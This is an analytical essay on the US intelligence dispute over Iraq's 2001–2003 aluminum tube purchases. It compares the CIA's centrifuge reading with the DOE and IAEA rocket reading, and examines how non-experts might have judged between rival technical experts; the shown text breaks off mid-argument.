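# The Iraq aluminum tubes dispute: how non-experts chose between rival technical experts

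## The tubes, the agencies and the question they had to answer

Between 2001 and 2003, US intelligence agencies disagreed about why Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope used in weapons. Scientists at the Department of Energy (DOE), whose national laboratories held most American centrifuge expertise, believed they were for small artillery rockets. The President, members of Congress and most of the intelligence officials with a say in the matter could not check the engineering themselves, so they had to judge between two groups of qualified people.

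Most of them sided with the CIA, and they were wrong. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country for weapons programs, concluded that rockets best explained the purchase.

The choice mattered a great deal. United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and at the end of 2000 the agencies still had no firm evidence of reconstitution, their term for the restarting of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. They were also nervous about missing it, because after the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq's program was far larger than any of them had supposed. The presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman (the WMD Commission) called the later discovery of the tubes the critical moment in the whole nuclear assessment. Its *Case Study* (2005) traced the agencies' misjudgment of the Iraqi program chiefly to their misreading of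 the tubes.

The commissioners also held that the question was largely technical and that its critical facts "were known or knowable" at the time. They knew the answer when they wrote this, and they admitted that hindsight is a hazard for bodies like theirs. But DOE had reached the right answer well before the war, so their claim is more than hindsight.

### What Iraq ordered

The fullest account of the purchase comes from David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector who had publicly challenged the centrifuge theory in September 2002. He interviewed the middlemen a year later. As Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, reconstructed the deal, Iraq's military procurement organization went to a private trader in Baghdad in 2000 and gave him about $900,000 to buy 60,000 tubes at $15 each. The trader turned to a company in Amman, Jordan. Its owner found an Australian supplier,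 and the supplier passed the job to a Chinese aluminum manufacturer near Hong Kong. Some of this rests on the word of businessmen with reasons to look innocent, and the Jordanian and Australian ends of the deal remembered their first contact differently. They agreed on the object itself:

| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm |
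| Length | 900 mm |
| Coating | anodized |
| Number in the order | 60,000 |

The label 7075 refers to a very strong aluminum alloy, and T6 to the heat treatment that hardens it. Alloys in this family are difficult to weld and corrode in moisture, and few companies have equipment that can press them into tubes. Anodizing gives the metal a protective oxide layer. The Chinese factory did not normally make 81 mm tubes. The Australian supplier sent samples 70 mm across, the standard size for the comparable American and Canadian rockets, but the buyers insisted on 81 mm.

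By May 2001 the factory had made only about 2,000 tubes. An Australian defense official had asked the supplier for a sample, and the supplier handed over one or two at Sydney airport. The first container left Hong Kong on 26 May. Within days Chinese officials passed on an American objection and asked the factory to stop production. CIA officers were present when the Jordanian government seized the container after it arrived. American analysts now had tubes to measure and test.

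Iraq kept trying to buy tubes through other traders, and in all it sought more than 100,000. The later orders had tighter tolerances, so the finished tubes could differ less from their stated dimensions. Both sides later argued at length about those tolerances.

### What a rotor does and what a motor case does

*Iraq* (2001), a short November paper by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces, explains how a centrifuge enriches uranium. Uranium hexafluoride gas enters a spinning tube, called the rotor, inside a casing. The spin presses the gas into a thin layer against the rotor's wall, and the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move closer to the wall than the lighter ones, which contain the uranium-235 that a weapon needs. Each machine enriches very little gas, so making enough enriched uranium for one or two weapons a year typically takes several thousand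 centrifuges running almost continuously.

The hard part of using centrifuges is keeping them running. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, examined centrifuges during the Second World War and gave them up because they broke down too soon.

A rocket motor case, the tube in which the propellant burns, has a shorter working life. It has to contain the pressure of the hot gas only until the fuel is gone. The Department of Energy's intelligence office explained in a technical note, *Iraq* (2002), that the stress on a centrifuge rotor comes from the speed of its rotation, while the stress on a solid-fuel rocket motor comes from the pressure inside it. The case must still be sound, since even a small corrosion pit can make the motor fail and kill whoever is firing it.

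Centrifuge rotors and rocket motor casings are both strong, light, straight tubes, and 7075-T6 aluminum can serve for either. DIA's analysts favored the centrifuge explanation but granted that the alloy could be acceptable for small rocket motors. The DOE scientists granted that Iraq could modify the tubes to make rotors. By 2002 every agency agreed that a centrifuge built from these tubes was possible. They disagreed about Iraq's purpose and about how much that possibility counted as evidence of it.

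All the experts agreed that the tubes could be used for enrichment, but that was almost no help in deciding which side was right. The WMD Commission found that many CIA and DIA analysts nonetheless took the agreement as a sign that Iraq was restarting its program.

### Why the ban could not settle it

Iraq had no right to import the tubes, and it used intermediaries to buy them. This was almost no help in determining what the tubes were for, though it might look like the one piece of evidence that someone could judge without engineering knowledge.

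Albright explains that Security Council resolutions allowed Iraq to possess aluminum tubing above a certain strength only if it imported the tubing through the United Nations, put it to civilian or other permitted uses and let inspectors monitor it. Iraq had met none of these conditions, so the order was illegal whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. The Department of Energy made the same point about tubes already in the country, which Iraq had to declare to inspectors "regardless of their end use". The Defense Intelligence Agency was therefore correct to describe the purchase as "in violation of UN Sanctions", but the violation did not show what the tubes were for.

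The buyers' lies also could not show whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, since a smuggler of either needed a cover story. After the Chinese authorities intervened, the Australian supplier asked his Jordanian customer what the tubes were for. The customer said that a firm in Canada would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars, and a letter from the firm, signed "Bob Abraham", confirmed this. When Albright telephoned Mr. Abraham in October 2003, he reached the owner of the Jordanian company. It was more useful to ask how hard the buyers had tried to hide, and the DOE note judged that their secrecy looked like that of ordinary Iraqi military purchasing.

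Export controls on such tubing could also mislead. Governments impose them partly because centrifuge builders can use the tubing. The British government's public dossier of 24 September 2002 mentioned the controls but added that the government had no definitive intelligence tying the tubes to a nuclear program. Prime Minister Tony Blair, addressing Parliament the same day, repeated the part about controls and centrifuges but left out the caveat.

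### The main dates

- **March 2001.** US agencies received reports that Iraq was seeking tubes of 7075-T6 aluminum. The following month, according to an investigation that The New York Times published in October 2004, a junior CIA analyst began to champion the centrifuge theory.
- **Mid-2001.** Jordan seized the first container.
- **8 September 2002.** The New York Times published a front-page story on the tubes, based on unnamed officials who said Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, cited the tubes on television that day. The Washington Times had reported the purchase in July, but it named the metal as stainless steel and attracted little notice.
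- **October 2002.** The agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their joint written judgment, on Iraq's weapons programs. The majority took the CIA's side on the tubes.
- **5 February 2003.** Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges.
- **7 March 2003.** Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of any intended use except rockets. The invasion began later that month.
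- **July 2004.** The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported on the prewar assessments.
- **6 October 2004.** Charles Duelfer, who directed the Iraq Survey Group's work, testified on its findings at a Senate hearing, printed as *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004).
- **March 2005.** The WMD Commission reported.

### Who knew centrifuges, who knew rockets

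DOE was the government's main source of nuclear expertise. Its laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had worked on the American gas centrifuge program until the government cancelled it in 1985, and specialists there and at the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories reviewed the CIA's theory. Many of them also knew Iraq's earlier centrifuge work in detail. They thought the tubes were poorly suited to rotors and more likely meant for the Nasser 81, an 81 mm Iraqi artillery rocket copied from an Italian air-to-ground rocket, the Medusa. But DOE's intelligence office believed, on other grounds, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. In its September 2002 note, the office therefore supported the administration's larger conclusion but rejected its best-known evidence.

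At the CIA, the case for centrifuges came from WINPAC, the agency's centre for weapons intelligence. The leading advocate, whom the press called Joe, had centrifuge experience from the Oak Ridge program. Albright reports that Joe had worked there on a significantly different kind of machine and had no first-hand knowledge of the older aluminum-rotor design to which he compared the tubes. That difference mattered a good deal to other centrifuge engineers, but a senator or a cabinet secretary would have heard only that the CIA's expert had built centrifuges too.

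The National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), part of the US Army, was officially the national expert on conventional weapons, including rockets. Its analysts judged that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies.

The other agencies had far less basis for judging the tubes. DIA, which studied foreign armed forces, sided with the CIA. The National Security Agency intercepts communications and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets satellite images. Neither skill helps much in assessing a tube's wall thickness, yet both agencies took a position when the NIE was drafted. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) had no centrifuge laboratory in its own department and accepted the judgment of DOE's specialists. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC), a standing panel for nuclear questions, might have brought the specialists together, but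 it never evaluated the tubes, according to an official who spoke to Albright.

Outside the American government, the IAEA came closest to knowing both centrifuges and rockets, and it agreed with DOE. Some of its staff had spent years at Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, where they had built and run centrifuges with aluminum rotors. Its inspectors had also seen thousands of tubes with the same dimensions as the disputed ones at Iraqi rocket facilities in the 1990s.

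A generalist in Washington who wanted to defer to the proper authority had two to choose from. The nuclear authority thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuge rotors and were probably meant for rockets. The rocket authority, NGIC, thought they were poorly suited to rocket bodies, which seemed to leave centrifuges, and the WMD Commission found that this opinion made the CIA's analysts more confident of their own. If both authorities were right about the poor fit, Iraq was buying tubes that suited neither purpose. That was possible, since a country under sanctions may buy what it can get, but it was a reason to ask how each group had reached its view. A generalist could ask, without knowing any engineering, whether NGIC had compared the tubes with Iraq's own 81 mm rocket. NGIC's two principal rocket analysts later said that they had not known the rocket's dimensions.

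## The two readings of the tubes, each at its strongest

The argument over the tubes mixed up three questions: whether Iraq could make centrifuge rotors out of them, whether they were well suited to that use, and whether Iraq bought them for it. The agencies agreed only on the first. A broader, separate question was whether Iraq was restarting its nuclear program at all. The table gives the American agencies' positions in October 2002 and the IAEA's in March 2003.

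| | Could the tubes become rotors? | Were they suited to it? | Did Iraq buy them for it? | Was Iraq restarting its program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | Well enough for Iraq | Most likely | Yes |
| DOE | Yes | Poorly | Probably not | Yes |
| INR | Yes | Poorly, on DOE's word | Probably not | Not shown |
| IAEA | Yes, after much redesign | Poorly | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |

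Tenet (2003) said in *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* that, since everyone agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges, the agencies differed only about Iraq's intent. This leaves out whether the tubes were suitable for that use, and DOE based its view of Iraq's intent largely on its judgment that they would make poor rotors.

Suitability matters because an order for tubes points to a centrifuge program only if such a program would be more likely than a rocket program to place that order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a centrifuge program would choose tubes like these one time in ten and a rocket program nine times in ten. Someone who initially thought the two programs equally likely would then put the odds at nine to one for rockets. The agreement that the tubes could be made into rotors means only that the chance of a centrifuge program choosing them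 is above zero.

The starting odds matter too. Someone who started out thinking a centrifuge program nine times likelier than a rocket program would finish at even odds. CIA analysts were therefore entitled to consider what they knew of Iraq's past, which was the strongest part of their case.

### The case for centrifuges

In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, they based this judgment on having detected no formal, coordinated weapons program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been working on several methods of enrichment at once. Tenet cited a 1996 IAEA report that Iraq could have finished its first device as early as late 1992 without the war. The agencies' estimate was off by years because they had taken a lack of evidence as reassurance.

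Iraq's conduct afterwards gave little reason to relax. It hid documents and equipment, and admitted to a large enrichment effort in 1991 only when inspectors confronted it with evidence. It gave a fuller account in 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed Iraq's military industries. In 1994 all the agencies, including DOE, had agreed through their joint nuclear committee, JAEIC, that Iraq was determined to restart its program in secret, would most likely choose gas centrifuges and would work hard to hide them. The tubes that turned up in 2001 seemed to fit that forecast.

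By 1997 JAEIC thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon, but it could not say whether that period had already begun. The inspectors left the following year. Human sources contradicted one another, some reporting low-level theoretical research and others a complete halt. Tenet later said in *Speech of CIA Director George Tenet* that "we couldn't forget" how close Iraq had come to a weapon in the early 1990s. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the drafting of NIEs, also observed that analysts in 2002 feared another surprise like the one in 1991.

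Vice President Cheney made the same argument in public. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported in August that he had reminded his audience that the West had underestimated Saddam before. The newspaper also quoted the latest unclassified estimate, from that January, in which the agencies still thought Iraq would need several years to make enough material for a weapon, even if the UN lifted its sanctions.

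The discovery in 1991 that Iraq's nuclear program was larger than US intelligence had thought made it reasonable to believe that Iraq could have a hidden program, and to be less reassured by the failure to find one. But it was a poor reason to trust the CIA's engineers over DOE's. A person who received classified briefings told Albright that the CIA believed DOE had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and was doing so again. The CIA had also missed the scale of the program, so the record could not show whose judgment to trust on the tubes.

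Stuart Cohen, who was acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council when the NIE came out, denied that the agencies had overcompensated. In the CIA's *Iraq's WMD Programs* (2003), he wrote that they had learned from the past how hard Iraqi weapons work is to detect. That is a sensible lesson, but it concerns what analysts might be failing to see, and they already had the tubes to examine.

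Critics objected that the tubes would make poor rotors. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons centre, conceded that the older centrifuge designs they had in mind were not ideal, but argued that Iraq would build what it could. Its better machines had depended on foreign engineers, and designs with aluminum rotors were the only ones it had built without extensive foreign help.

Some outsiders found this persuasive. In the Weekly Standard article *Tubes of Mass Destruction*, Simon Henderson (2002) pointed out that Iraqi scientists in the 1980s had used declassified American data to build calutrons, which enrich uranium by an old electromagnetic method. He added that Pakistan's first set of linked centrifuges had used aluminum machines. A state that cannot get modern equipment may well choose equipment that an American laboratory would reject.

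This seems to me the best argument on the CIA's side, because it meets DOE's objection directly.

The argument that sanctions might have led Iraq's centrifuge engineers to accept tubes that an American designer would turn down has two weaknesses. An analyst can use it to excuse almost any mismatch between the tubes and a working centrifuge. It also applies equally to rocket engineers, who were under the same sanctions, and so weakens the Army analysts' objection that the tubes were a poor choice for rocket bodies.

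### The magnets, the balancing machines and the rest

Besides the tubes, most agencies in the October 2002 NIE, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools. A centrifuge plant would need such equipment. They also cited Iraq's efforts to rebuild its staff of weapons specialists and activity at several suspect sites. A rocket program could explain the tubes, but the other purchases still needed an explanation, and even DOE found them worrying.

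Each item was weak on its own. All the equipment had ordinary industrial or military uses, and no report directly tied it to a nuclear program. The sources on the magnet plant indicated that the magnets were probably for missiles. The NIE said that many of the plant's staff had worked on centrifuges before the Gulf War, but they had worked on electromagnetic enrichment. The claim that Saddam took a personal interest in the tubes came from a single report by a foreign intelligence service, and two CIA officers who had attended the same meeting remembered the conversation differently.

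Tenet defended the estimate by calling the tubes only one of six elements behind the judgment on reconstitution. The *Case Study* concluded that the other elements did not make a persuasive case without the tubes. Combining the elements also risked circular reasoning, because an analyst who already believed the tubes were for centrifuges could conclude that the magnets were nuclear too, and then treat the magnets as further evidence about the tubes.

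DOE made a different mistake with the same evidence. It believed Iraq was restarting its nuclear program because of the other purchases, the specialists, the suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. No other agency gave the uranium reports much weight, and the documents behind the claim about Niger proved to be forgeries. The commissioners called DOE's position flawed. It was consistent, since Iraq could have been buying rocket tubes and pursuing a bomb at the same time. But a cabinet secretary who turned to the leading skeptics about the tubes would have heard them agree that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program.

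Inspectors later examined the magnets, and ElBaradei reported the results in his IAEA statement of 7 March 2003, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraq had used its earlier purchases in missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. None of the magnets it had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. ElBaradei's experts thought Iraq probably knew how to make suitable ones, so they kept monitoring. The NIE was drafted five months before his statement, without these results.

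### What a missed bomb costs

Another argument was that a government should act before it is sure if overlooking a bomb is far worse than raising a false alarm. Condoleezza Rice gave the best-known version on CNN on 8 September 2002, when she said "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." Cohen made a related point in the CIA statement, warning against waiting to connect the dots "until the dots have become a straight line".

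The argument is sound, and a small calculation shows how far it goes. Let *p* be the probability that the tubes are for centrifuges. Let *M* be the cost of letting them through if they are, and *F* the cost of seizing them if they are for rockets. Assume that a seizure prevents the whole loss. Seizing the tubes is then the better choice whenever

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Take *p* as 10 percent, *M* as 100 and *F* as 1. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

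| | If for centrifuges (10%) | If for rockets (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the tubes through | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Seize them | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Seizing the tubes is clearly better, even though they are nine times as likely to be for rockets as for centrifuges. Given these harms, it remains better as long as the chance of centrifuges is above about 1 percent. An official could therefore have fully believed DOE and still ordered the seizure, and Iraq had no right to the tubes anyway.

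A mistaken seizure would have done some diplomatic harm. The Australian supplier told Albright that, according to managers at the Chinese factory, the United States was prepared to use military action to stop the shipment. If the operation had caught only rocket parts, American officials would have had to explain it to the Chinese and Jordanian governments. But even if *F* is 5 instead of 1, the expected loss from seizing the tubes is 4.5, still less than half that of letting them through.

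Suppose a mistaken war does 50 units of harm on the same scale, and ignore the harm a justified war would do. If *p*, the chance that the tubes were for centrifuges, is 10 percent, the expected harm is 45 from going to war and 10 from doing nothing. War becomes the better choice only when *p* exceeds one in three.

The probability stayed at 10 percent throughout. The great harm that could follow from missing a bomb is a reason to act on a small chance, but it doesn't make the chance any larger. If analysts raise their estimate to 60 percent as a precaution, and officials then weigh the same harm, it is counted twice. In this example, the adjustment would be enough to tip the decision toward war.

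Cohen insisted that intelligence estimates are "policy neutral" and leave the choice of action to policymakers. By that standard, the analysts' job was to report a small chance as a small chance, and they could have done so long before the evidence formed a clear pattern.

### The case for rockets

DOE and the IAEA started from the rockets Iraq was already known to make. After the 1991 war Iraq declared a stock of 160,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, which it said were for short-range rockets. According to Albright, rocket production and spoilage had reduced the stock to about 50,000 by 1998. The IAEA had records of Iraq buying such tubes as far back as the late 1980s. When its experts heard about the new order in the summer of 2001, the obvious explanation was that Iraq was buying more tubes for its rockets.

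Unlike the rocket explanation, the centrifuge explanation required a hidden program, and it also required Iraqi engineers to give up better designs they had already tested. Iraq still had tens of thousands of these tubes, which made a new order a little hard to explain on either reading, but spoilage made a new order for rockets easier to understand.

The skeptics also pointed to how little evidence there was that Iraq was acquiring the other centrifuge parts. All the agencies agreed in the NIE that about 25,000 centrifuges built from such tubes could make enough uranium for roughly two weapons a year. Each centrifuge would need other parts besides its rotor, and Iraq could not legally import many of the materials for them. American intelligence had seen no purchases on the scale needed for 25,000 machines. CIA analysts could cite reports about magnets and balancing machines, but these were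 few and ambiguous.

Defenders of the CIA's reading could also reply that Iraq was good at hiding things, as 1991 had shown, but Iraq had bought the tubes openly. The Australian supplier said that his company had found the Jordanian firm's request on an aluminum industry website, and the two sides negotiated by ordinary telephone, e-mail and fax. Before 1991, Iraq had bought centrifuge parts in secret. Anyone who accepted the CIA's reading had to believe that Iraq was now hiding almost every part of a huge centrifuge project while shopping openly for its rotors. In its September 2002 note, the Department of Energy called conventional military uses "more plausible".

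Inspections resumed in late 2002. On 14 February 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had verified that Iraq was making such rockets, but was still investigating whether the tubes were for centrifuges. By 7 March, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear program and thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges. At most sites, industry had decayed badly as foreign support ended, skilled workers left and equipment was poorly maintained. This decline bears on WINPAC's best argument, which relied on Iraq building what it could, because Iraq could now build much less.

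The inspectors relied partly on documents and interviews supplied by a government that had deceived them before. They checked the documents and interviews against each other and against what they saw at the sites. ElBaradei promised continued monitoring because some uncertainty would always remain. A determined skeptic could still have doubted the inspectors in March 2003, but by then the doubt rested mostly on Iraq's history and very little on anything found there.

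### The State Department's dissent

INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, said in the dissent printed with the NIE that it relied on DOE for its engineering analysis, so its support was not a second engineering opinion. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, an article on the CIA and Iraq's supposed bomb program, says the bureau's analysts "didn't contribute much new thought".

That is fair on the engineering, but INR also listed reasons of its own: the very large number of tubes, the way the Iraqis had tested them, and how little care the buyers had taken over secrecy. Someone with no training in centrifuges can notice that an order is enormous or that a supposedly secret buyer is careless. Armies use up artillery rockets in large numbers, so a huge order is less surprising if the tubes are for rockets.

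INR disagreed with DOE on the wider question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. It found that some of the other purchases were apparently for Iraq's missile program. Nobody knew whether the planned magnet production line would suit centrifuges. INR was concerned about the machine tools because they could help Iraq rebuild the industry a nuclear program needs, but nothing clearly tied them to such a program. It called the reports of uranium purchases in Africa "highly dubious".

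Most agencies also thought Iraq had restarted its program around December 1998, when the inspectors left. But INR noted that some purchasing efforts had begun well before then, which made the inspectors' departure a less convincing turning point.

INR believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire related capabilities. It allowed that Iraq might have a full program but considered the evidence inadequate to support that judgment. It also refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb, because it could not put a timetable on work it did not see happening. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. INR had credited Iraq with somewhat more activity, but it came closer to this finding than any other American agency that took part in the estimate.

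## Did the tubes fit Iraq's rockets?

The disputed tubes had the same alloy, diameter, wall thickness and length as tubes that Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s. An official cleared to read the intelligence could have seen this without engineering training by comparing the new order with a description of Iraq's own rocket.

The rocket was the Nasser 81. According to Albright's history of it, Iraq bought more than 100,000 Medusa rockets from an Italian firm in 1985 and fired most of them from helicopters in its war with Iran. The next year, Iraq's military procurement organization decided to copy the Medusa as a ground weapon, fired from a launcher with 48 barrels. It had no drawings, so its engineers measured the Italian parts. Iraq then bought in Europe the 160,000 tubes it declared after the Gulf War. Its factories had to shorten the tubes slightly and thread them to use them as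 motor cases.

| | Alloy | Outer diameter | Wall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought, 2000–2002 | 7075-T6 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Tubes Iraq bought for rockets in the 1980s | 7075-T6 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm, cut to 868 mm |
| Italian Medusa | 7075-T6 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 868 mm |
| American Mark 66 | 7075-T6 | 70 mm | 1.8 mm | 916 mm |

Information about the match was available inside the agencies. Iraq declared in 1996 that it used this alloy in the Nasser 81, and the IAEA listed the rocket in its catalogs of Iraqi weapons. In July 2001, the CIA's leading advocate of the centrifuge theory presented it to the IAEA in Vienna. He did not then know of Iraq's earlier tube orders, an official told Albright. In August 2001, fourteen months before the NIE came out, DOE published detailed assessments of the Nasser 81's tubes, including their dimensions, according to the *Case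 Study*.

The commissioners called the tubes "a precise fit" for Iraq's rockets and considered the failure to recognize this the worst error in the affair. They thought it more debatable whether the tubes were suitable for centrifuges.

Iraq would have ordered exactly these tubes if it wanted to make more Nasser 81s. If it wanted them for centrifuges, it would have had to arrive at the same figures by coincidence or choose them as a disguise. Either was possible, so the four matching entries did not prove that the tubes were for rockets.

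### How the Army's specialists missed the match

NGIC, the Army center whose opinion others trusted because of its reputation on conventional weapons, judged in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be meant for rocket motor cases. Its analysts objected to the alloy, the wall thickness and the tolerances. They were wrong about the alloy and the wall thickness, and they had no basis for their objection to the tolerances.

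NGIC's analysts should have recognized the alloy. Rocket engineers at the Department of Defense said that Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used 7075-T6 in rockets. The Medusa was a lightweight rocket of a kind first developed for firing from aircraft, and NGIC later conceded in written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee that such rockets typically have motor cases made of this alloy.

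The mistake about the walls probably came from comparing the tubes with the wrong rockets. The Brookings article describes a chart in which NGIC compared them with two American models, the Mark 40 and the Mark 66. The tubes' 3.3 mm walls do look thick next to the Mark 66's 1.8 mm walls, but Iraq's own rocket also had 3.3 mm walls. The comparison should at least have shown that the tubes' alloy, 7075-T6, was suitable for rockets, since the Mark 66 is made of it too.

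NGIC also called the tolerances "excessive". The commissioners found that it did not know the tolerances of the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable American rockets, so it is unclear what NGIC was comparing the tubes with.

NGIC's two main rocket analysts said in their defense that they had no access to the IAEA's information and had never received DOE's reports. If so, the people who distributed those reports share the blame. But the analysts were judging whether the tubes suited Iraqi rockets, and they must have known they lacked the measurements of the Iraqi rocket with the same diameter. The Senate committee called their work a "serious lapse", and the commissioners agreed.

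The CIA had a chance to correct the mistake. One of its officers, knowing that Iraq had probably copied the Medusa, suggested getting the Italian rocket's exact dimensions and specifications to test the agency's judgment that the tubes were for centrifuges. The agency turned the request down in early September 2002, saying it had already made that judgment and did not need the information. Neither the CIA nor DIA obtained the specifications until well after the invasion began.

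If the CIA had asked, it would have learned that Iraq's tubes matched the Italian ones almost perfectly in size and metal. It would also have learned that Iraq was now demanding more precise tubes than the Italians had, which favored the CIA's own view.

### Why such tight tolerances?

CIA and DIA analysts argued that the tubes were too well made for rockets. Tight tolerances raise the cost of a tube and make it harder to manufacture, and an army has little reason to pay for precision in something it will fire once. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a chapter of its 2004 report, later printed the limits from Iraq's drawings and from the Italian original:

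| | Permitted outer diameter | Permitted inner diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 81.0–81.4 mm | 74.4–74.9 mm |
| Iraqi drawings of 1993 and 1997 | 80.8–81.2 mm | 74.1–74.5 mm |
| Iraqi specification after 2000 | 80.9–81.0 mm | 74.4–74.5 mm |
| Tubes Iraq made itself, 2003 | 80.9–81.2 mm | 74.4–74.6 mm |

After 2000, Iraq allowed the tubes' outer diameter to vary by only 0.1 mm, a quarter of what the Italians allowed. DOE's specialists acknowledged that this precision seemed excessive for a conventional rocket.

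They replied that such tight tolerances would be peculiar in a centrifuge program too. The tolerances were looser than those Iraq had earlier set for centrifuge parts, and the tubes needed so much reworking to become rotors that their initial precision would mostly be wasted. Tolerances that are odd for both uses give little reason to favor either. DOE added that inexperienced engineers who copy a device commonly set tighter tolerances than it needs.

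Inspectors found a good deal to support this when they returned to Iraq. They examined five versions of the same order, and the tolerances had not moved steadily in one direction. The limit on wall thickness was ten times tighter in the first of the new orders than in the 1980s, but only five times tighter in later ones. Other limits did tighten, and some were new. The Iraqi who had set them, who was not responsible for the overall cost, told the inspectors that he wanted to make the rockets more accurate and stop them from sticking in the launcher, as one had in a test before it blew up.

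Researchers at a US Navy laboratory in Maryland had considered a similar remedy to reduce the scatter of the 70 mm rocket that uses the Mark 66 motor. They looked at tightening the tolerances of part of the tube, but decided that making the rocket spin faster as it left the launcher would work better and cost less. One of them told Albright that tighter tolerances would also have improved accuracy.

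The Iraq Survey Group traced most of the new limits to a 17-member committee. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the head of Iraq's military industries, had set it up in 2000 to deal with the rocket's faults. Rockets of different weights fly different distances. According to the lead design engineer, the committee decided that the motor case's weight could vary by only 30 grams either way, and he derived the new diameters from that rule.

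A simple calculation is consistent with his account, since an engineer who started from the weight would arrive at these diameters. For a case 868 mm long in this alloy, the new limits allow the weight to vary by about 30 grams either side of the midpoint, a total spread of about 60 grams. The older Iraqi drawings allowed a spread of about 240 grams.

That does not make the weight rule sensible, and the Iraqis disagreed about it. The committee's chairman blamed the scatter mainly on misaligned parts. He also said that one aim was to return to the original Italian design, but that cannot explain limits tighter than the Italian ones. According to another account, many of the changes made no technical sense, and members had tightened specifications to look effective.

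Fear of punishment was another reason for the tight specifications. The lead production engineer made one limit, on the evenness of the tube wall, twice as tight as the rocket reportedly needed, so that imported tubes would be sure to pass military inspection. The state could hold someone liable for the cost of rejected parts and imprison him until he paid. Albright reports that the government also threatened to jail the Baghdad trader who had taken the first contract when he failed to deliver, and that he fled the country.

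The CIA also added the argument about tolerances late. It had already concluded that the tubes seized in Jordan in 2001 were for centrifuges, and those tubes had rough interiors and looser tolerances than the ones in later orders. Albright calls the tolerance argument contrived. It could still have been a good argument, but it cannot have been the reason for the CIA's original conclusion.

### The coating and the price

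Corrosion was a plainer explanation for the anodized coating. Iraq had left its uncoated tubes from the 1980s outdoors in wooden boxes, and they corroded. Some then failed pressure tests, and some of the rockets made from damaged tubes stuck in the launcher. A Baghdad engineering professor who investigated for the government blamed the lack of coating and the storage of the tubes outdoors, touching one another. According to the Iraq Survey Group, his recommendations led Iraq to ask for the coating and careful packing in its new orders. Huwaysh had seen the ruined tubes on a visit in 1998 and was angry, which gave the engineers another reason to take care.

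Rockets do not have to be anodized, and the Mark 66 motor is painted instead. But Iraq was making only about 10,000 rockets a year, so some of the 60,000 tubes would be in storage for years, where anodizing could help protect them from corrosion. The tubes seized in 2001 were already anodized, and according to Albright a centrifuge rotor does not need the coating. Powell nevertheless told the Security Council in February 2003 that an anodized coating on the latest batch was a sign of rising specifications.

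The argument from price was the easiest for an outsider to test. The NIE cited reports that Iraq had paid "up to" $17.50 a tube, and treated this as a high price that showed how much the purchase mattered to the regime. DOE asked an American manufacturer what it would charge for such tubes without the tight tolerances, and the manufacturer said $19.27. Iraq was therefore paying about 9 percent less for tubes made to tighter tolerances.

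One American price quote is only a rough guide to what a Chinese factory should charge a Jordanian trader, but it is enough to show that $17.50 was not extravagant. Other prices support this. The Jordanian company's owner told Albright that Russian firms had wanted as much as $37, and the tubes in Iraq's new orders cost about the same as its rocket tubes had in the 1980s. A second Baghdad trader, who took over the contract after the first one failed, told the IAEA that officials had pressed him much harder to finish a chemical plant than to find the tubes.

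### The cover story

NGIC called Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets "a poorly disguised cover story" and said Iraq was using it because it knew the tubes' nuclear purpose had been discovered. In a memorandum for senior officials, the CIA also called the rocket explanation a cover story and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the disagreement among American experts.

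Iraq had lied about its nuclear program for years, so its statements deserved little trust. But the evidence that the tubes matched its rockets did not depend on those statements, since inspectors had seen such tubes at its rocket plants years before the disputed order. Iraq could still have disguised a centrifuge program by choosing tubes that looked like rocket parts. A small example with illustrative numbers shows how much that possibility should matter.

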